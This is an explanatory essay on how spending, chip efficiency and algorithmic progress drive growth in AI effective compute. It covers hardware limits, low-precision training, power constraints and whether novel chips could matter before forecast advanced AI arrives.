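effective compute = spending × operations per dollar × algorithmic efficiency

The first two factors give the number of operations the hardware performs. The third converts it into the number a developer would have needed for the same result with the algorithms of an earlier year. Epoch AI uses this structure in an interactive forecasting model.

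An H100 that cost $30,000 and ran for five years at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed would perform about 2 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations (FLOP) per dollar. At that rate, a developer that spent $100 million would get about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If its algorithms were twice as efficient as those of the reference year, its effective compute would be about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Tripling either the chip's FLOP per dollar or the budget would triple effective compute.

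Two early models of this kind were influential. In 2020, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a model comparable to the human brain, then forecast when a developer could afford it, with a median of about 2050. In 2023, Tom Davidson added a feedback loop in which AI does a growing share of the research on chips and algorithms, and got a date around 2040. Computation and algorithms have both improved faster than Davidson expected.

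Newer models have largely replaced these two. *GATE* (2025) adds a simulated economy in which hardware and software research raises efficiency and companies pay extra to expand their computing capacity quickly. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, no longer relies on comparisons with the brain. Its model originally estimated the effective compute needed to automate coding from the length of the programming tasks AI can complete, and can now also use AI companies' revenue or the speedup that AI gives their engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

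### How much of the growth comes from chips?

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the cost of frontier training runs grows 3.5-fold a year, and AI chips' performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023. Multiplied together, these rates would give 5.2-fold annual growth in training computation, close to the fivefold growth that Epoch AI finds.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated the third factor in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*. They combined about 40 benchmarks into a single scale of ability and compared each model's score with its training computation. They found that each year, developers needed only about a sixth as much training computation as the year before to reach the same ability.

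| Factor | Growth per year | Share of total growth |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on a training run | 3.5-fold | 36% |
| Operations per dollar | 1.49-fold | 12% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 6-fold | 52% |
| Effective compute | about 30-fold | 100% |

(The shares use logarithms, so a fourfold increase counts as twice as much growth as a twofold one.)

Better chips therefore account for only about an eighth of the growth. This figure somewhat understates their importance, because developers might not have raised their budgets so fast if chips had stopped improving.

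Over the same period, models have become steadily more capable. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. Models without reasoning had improved by 6 points a year. Reasoning models did not need a new kind of chip, so one of the largest recent changes in the trend came from software.

Prices show a similar pattern. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, collected the cost of running benchmarks from April 2024 to late 2025 and fitted an equation of this form:

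log(price) = a + b × performance + c × time

Here c measures how quickly the price falls for a given level of performance. If c were −2 and time were in years, the price would fall by a factor of e², or about 7.4, each year. They found that the price of the cheapest models at each level of performance fell 5- to 10-fold a year.

To isolate the effect of algorithms, they looked only at open-weight models, which leave less room for high profit margins because many companies can host them. After dividing out the falling cost of hardware, they found an improvement of about threefold a year. Progress was uneven, though. On difficult science questions, the price of the highest level of performance fell 31-fold a year, while the price of the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. Epoch AI gives an even wider range, from 9- to 900-fold a year depending on the milestone.

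### What is a better chip worth in months?

If effective compute grows 30-fold a year, a one-off hardware gain is equivalent to

12 × log(gain) / log(30) months

of ordinary progress. The result depends on the growth rate, which is uncertain. Forethought, a research organisation, puts recent growth in effective compute at about 10-fold a year, so the table shows both.

| One-off gain | At 30-fold a year | At 10-fold a year |
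|---|---|---|
| 2.7 times | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| 10 times | 8 months | 12 months |
| 1,000 times | 2 years | 3 years |

If only physical computation counted, a tenfold gain would give a developer a 17-month lead, as calculated at the start. The lead is only eight months here because better algorithms also help a developer without the new chip catch up.

By this measure, even the thousandfold gain that Unconventional AI hopes for would bring new abilities only two or three years sooner than conventional chips would. That could still matter a great deal, for example if a government needed that time to prepare, or if only one company had the chip.

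The table favors new hardware in at least two ways. It applies the gain to all of a developer's work, but most analog chips can't train models. The calculation also assumes the new chip runs existing algorithms as well as current chips do. Extropic's Z1T models would need roughly ten times as many operations as GPT-2 to match it, so the first tenfold improvement in hardware would only offset the extra operations.

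The table also counts energy savings as price cuts. The 2.7-fold gain is the energy saving in the earlier example of a partly analog system, and electricity is a small part of the cost of AI computing. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, calculated that running a $30,000 H100 for five years would use about $3,000 of electricity. Cutting electricity use by a factor of 2.7 would lower the combined cost from $33,000 to about $31,100, giving the developer 6% more operations per dollar. That equals about six days of progress at the 30-fold rate, and even free electricity would equal only about ten. Savings on cooling and power equipment would add to this, but the gain would approach 3.5 months only if electricity, rather than money, limited how many chips the developer could run.

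### Why the rate of growth matters more

A lasting change in the growth rate matters more every year, unlike a one-off gain. If chips stopped getting cheaper per operation and nothing else changed, effective compute would grow about 20-fold a year instead of 30-fold. After two and a half years, the loss would outweigh a one-off 2.7-fold gain. Developers would be seven months behind the old trend after five years and 14 months behind after ten.

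Even these delays are fairly short, but the estimates assume that algorithms would improve just as fast with less computation. That is doubtful, because researchers need computers to test new ideas. Some ideas also prove useful only at large scale, as the transformer's growing lead over the LSTM showed.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) makes the extreme opposite assumption, that algorithmic progress depends only on the computation available for experiments and that more researchers make no difference. Suppose that growth in computation fell from 5-fold to 2.2-fold a year, which is half as fast on a logarithmic scale. If algorithms kept improving 6-fold a year, total progress would slow by about a quarter. If algorithmic progress slowed in proportion to computation, total progress would slow by half.

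Hardware would matter even more once spending stopped growing. Spending can't grow 3.5-fold a year for very long, because a $1 billion training run would become a $150 billion one in four years, although Epoch AI expects the current trends to last through 2030. Once that growth ended, better chips, which account for an eighth of progress now, would be the only remaining source of growth in a model where algorithms depend only on computation, so they could determine how fast AI improves overall.

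### Did different chips lead to different progress?

The leading developers already use several kinds of chip, which allows a rough natural experiment. Google trained Gemini 3 Pro on its own TPUs, according to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. OpenAI has trained mainly on Nvidia's GPUs. Anthropic trains and runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. The table uses Epoch AI's data to show each developer's best score to date on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of each month.

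| | OpenAI (mainly Nvidia) | Google (TPUs) | Anthropic (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 142.7 | 135.2 | 134.3 |
| June 2025 | 147.5 | 145.8 | 143.0 |
| February 2026 | 156.2 | 154.6 | 155.0 |
| July 2026 | 161.7 | 154.6 | 162.5 |

In February 2026, the three scored within 1.6 points of one another, which is about six weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The uncertainty in each score was larger than that gap.

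OpenAI's big lead in December 2024 came from the new training method behind its reasoning model o1. Google passed o1's score three and a half months later and Anthropic about five months later, and neither switched to OpenAI's hardware to do it. Google's low score in July 2026 came from a model it released in February. The models it released between then and July were smaller, and two of them nearly matched that score.

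Developers that use the same chips can also have scores that are far apart. xAI relies on Nvidia, as OpenAI does, but its Grok 4.5 scored 153.9 in July 2026, nearly 8 points behind OpenAI's best model and slightly further behind than Google was. The differences between developers therefore seem to depend more on their methods, budgets and release dates than on who made their chips.

The evidence is weakest for Amazon's chips, because Anthropic has not disclosed how much of each model's training ran on them. *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026) reports that Trainium has been very good for inference but less suitable for training research, where people keep trying new designs and need software that supports all of them. Anthropic runs finished models on Trainium and uses it to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. It may come to use Trainium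 more for training, as Amazon has agreed to provide up to 5 gigawatts of capacity, including future generations of the chip, for training and running Anthropic's models. Most developers disclose less than Anthropic does. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* notes that Epoch AI's database gives the training hardware for only 38% of notable closed models.

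Even with full disclosure, this would compare manufacturers rather than kinds of computing. GPUs, TPUs and Trainium are all digital chips built to multiply matrices, and all three companies use them to train transformers. Their researchers also read the same papers and sometimes move between companies. The similar progress shows that a rich developer does not need Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI computing than any other company at the end of 2025, thanks mainly to its own chips. But nobody has spent comparable sums on training with analog or oscillator chips, so the comparison can't show how far a rich developer would get with them.

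### How much better can digital chips get?

The argument that hardware makes little difference assumes that digital chips will keep improving. Physics sets a limit. Nearly all digital chips use a type of circuit called CMOS, and Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu estimated the least energy it could use for one operation:

energy = N × Q + N × C × L × V²

N is the number of transistors that switch during the operation, and Q is the energy each one loses as heat. The second part is the energy needed to charge the wires between them, assuming one wire per transistor. It depends on the wires' capacitance per metre (C), their average length (L) and the voltage (V).

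An ideal chip might switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for a 4-bit operation and run at 0.1 to 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today. With the middle value of every estimated range, the transistors and the wires would each use about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules. Lowering the voltage would save the most energy, because halving it cuts the energy used in the wires to a quarter. But if the voltage is too low, the chip can't reliably distinguish a 1 from a 0.

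They drew many random values from these ranges and got a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule. They expect the energy of a multiplication to grow with the square of the number of bits, so this is equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per joule. An H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹², which leaves room for a 207-fold improvement. They put the chance that progress stops before that point at 50%. One standard deviation is a factor of five, so the limit could easily be a 40-fold or a 1,000-fold improvement.

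GPU efficiency has historically doubled every 2.7 years. At that rate, a 207-fold improvement would take about 21 years, until the early 2040s, so the limit would matter little to forecasts for the next few years but a lot to claims about long-run trends. The estimate doesn't cover analog, in-memory or optical designs. It also leaves out reversible chips, which would recover much of the energy that ordinary circuits turn into heat. Computing as a whole could therefore keep getting more efficient even if conventional chips reach their limit.

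The same limit would eventually affect prices. If an H100 became 100 times cheaper to buy but used as much power as before, its five-year cost would fall only tenfold, from $33,000 to $3,300, and electricity would make up 91% of the new total. Energy savings, which barely reduce a buyer's total cost today, would then reduce it almost proportionally.

### Is there any room left in lower precision?

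Chip makers have also gained speed by using fewer bits per number. Training moved from 32 bits to 16 and then partly to 8, and newer chips support 4. This can't continue for long, because two more halvings would leave only one bit per number.

The latest step also gained less than the number of bits suggests. In Nvidia's own tests, a GPU trained a model at 1,165 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers, 1,547 with 8-bit and 1,850 with 4-bit. Going from 8 bits to 4 increased speed by only 20%. The whole step from 16 bits to 4 made training 1.59 times faster, which is worth about seven weeks of progress at the 30-fold rate. One reason is that some layers have to stay at higher precision. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (2026) confirms this in models with up to 30 billion weights trained on up to a trillion tokens.

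Four-bit training also makes models slightly worse. In *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining*, Kim, Saha and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 430 million weights using different combinations of existing methods. The best 4-bit version had a loss 1.07% higher than the 16-bit version.

More training may not remove all of this error. Suppose the ideal value of a weight is 0.25, but the chip can only use 0 or 1. The training program keeps a precise copy of the weight and rounds it for each calculation. When the copy rounds to 0, the result is too low, so training pushes the copy up. Once the copy passes 0.5, it rounds to 1. The result is then much too high, so training pushes the copy back down. The weight keeps switching between 0 and 1 and never settles on 0, the better of the two.

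Kim and colleagues' formula for predicting loss includes such lasting errors. It implies that larger training budgets call for higher precision, because the lasting error becomes a bigger share of what is left to improve. If that holds at the frontier, the largest developers will gain least from 4-bit chips. But the largest model they tested had only 910 million weights, and models with hundreds of times as many may behave differently.

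Predictions that lower precision would stop yielding progress have sometimes come too early. According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Tim Dettmers thought earlier work on precision showed that the field had reached the limits of quantization. Together with physical limits, he argued, this made "the perfect storm for the end of scale". Since then, 4-bit training has come close to matching 16-bit training, and the computation used for frontier models has continued to grow. Dettmers was probably right that little room remains to reduce precision, but wrong about how soon that would slow AI down.

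### What if power runs short?

Scarce electricity raises the value of efficient chips far more than expensive electricity does. A site with one gigawatt for its servers can run about 770,000 H100s at 1.3 kilowatts each. If a new chip did the same work with 2.7 times less energy, the site could run nearly 2.1 million of them. The developer would get 2.7 times as much computing from the site but would have to buy 1.3 million more chips, which would cost about $39 billion at the H100's price.

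Efficient hardware is therefore most valuable to a company that has plenty of money but can't get enough power. This describes the largest American developers better than the Chinese ones, who have more trouble getting good chips than getting electricity. A company short of power has other options, such as spreading its training over several sites. Those options limit how much it would pay for an efficient chip that needed new software.

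### Do new paradigms always replace exhausted ones?

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued in *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) that limits like these apply only to one technology at a time. He plotted the calculations per second that a fixed sum had bought since about 1900. The curve rose faster and faster as electromechanical calculators gave way to relays, then vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Each technology improved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as it approached its limits, which increased the pressure to find a replacement. Kurzweil expected three-dimensional circuits to come next.

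If this pattern continues, forecasters don't need to know which hardware will win. Analog, optical or reversible chips might take over when ordinary digital chips reach their limit, and the overall trend would barely change. The history of AI computing offers some support for this. Single-processor speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s, but GPUs kept computing power growing by doing more operations at once.

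Critics dispute both the pattern and its use as a law. In 2011, Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected that such "laws" only describe past trends, which may not continue. New technology depends on research, which is not guaranteed to succeed on time. The economist William Nordhaus found in 2007 that the long-run growth of computing power changed sharply around the Second World War, which fits badly with a smooth curve from 1900.

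Slowing gains in energy efficiency are also a problem for Kurzweil's view. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates that operations per joule doubled every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2000, but only every 2.7 years after that. No new paradigm has yet restored the old rate.

Kurzweil's examples also involved easier changes than the ones AI might need. Vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits can all carry out the same digital logic, so programmers could keep their methods as the parts changed. A crossbar that multiplies matrices would allow something similar, at least for inference. Oscillators or devices that learn in place would require new models and training methods, and the industry would have to switch while GPUs were still improving. Kurzweil's history is therefore better evidence that computing will keep getting cheaper than that a completely different kind of chip will take over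 smoothly.

### Could new hardware arrive in time?

A new chip takes years to reach large numbers of users. Design alone typically takes two to three years, according to Hooker. The manufacturer then has to increase production, and programmers have to write software. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, though some of these steps can happen in parallel. Even a smaller change, such as a new number format, spreads slowly. Epoch AI's *Widespread adoption of new numeric formats took 3-4 years in past cycles* finds that 16-bit formats took about three years to reach half of new models and up to five to become the default. If 8-bit training follows that pattern, it will become standard around 2028.

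A radically new chip that engineers began designing now would probably not do much of the world's AI computing before the early 2030s. If digital chips keep improving 1.49-fold a year, they will do about five times as much work per dollar in four years, so a tenfold advantage over today's chips would shrink to about twofold by the time the new chip arrived.

Current forecasts put very advanced AI much sooner. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In their previous forecast, less than three months earlier, even the author with the shortest timeline gave a 50% chance of superhuman AI researchers before 2029.

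The main reason for the change was an estimate by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR judged that Anthropic was progressing at about twice the historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues also extrapolated several other trends, which mostly gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Even if they are wrong by two years, the first AI systems of this kind will almost certainly run on digital chips already in production or in the late stages of design.

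Faster progress also makes a one-off hardware gain matter less. If AI development permanently sped up from 30-fold to 900-fold a year, which is twice the rate on a logarithmic scale, a tenfold hardware gain would equal four months of progress instead of eight.

AI might shorten the wait for new chips. In 2021, Google researchers reported in *Nature* that an AI system could arrange the blocks of a chip in under six hours, a job that takes engineers months. Other researchers disputed how well the system compared with existing tools. Unconventional AI says AI tools have sped up its work on oscillator chips. The effect on software may be larger. Chen and Patel report that Amazon's engineers are rapidly improving Trainium's software with AI coding agents, although it is still far less mature than Nvidia's. If agents can write the missing software for any new chip, one of the main disadvantages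 Hooker described will become much smaller.

Factories are harder to speed up than design and programming. Suppose a new chip needs three years of design and programming, then two years of manufacturing and construction. If AI made design and programming three times faster, the total would fall from five years to three. If it made them instantaneous, the chip would still take two years. AI might eventually speed up construction too, but machines, materials and building work would still take time.

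What happens during those years depends on whether AI researchers can keep improving AI without more computing power. Forethought uses r for the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come faster, even on the same chips. Forethought puts r at 1.2 in its median estimate, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and gives about a 60% chance that software progress would keep accelerating after AI takes over the research. In that case, AI could change enormously before any new hardware mattered. If progress instead depends on experiments that need more and more computation, as in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for computer time. Better chips would then be worth more, and those researchers would have a strong reason to design them.
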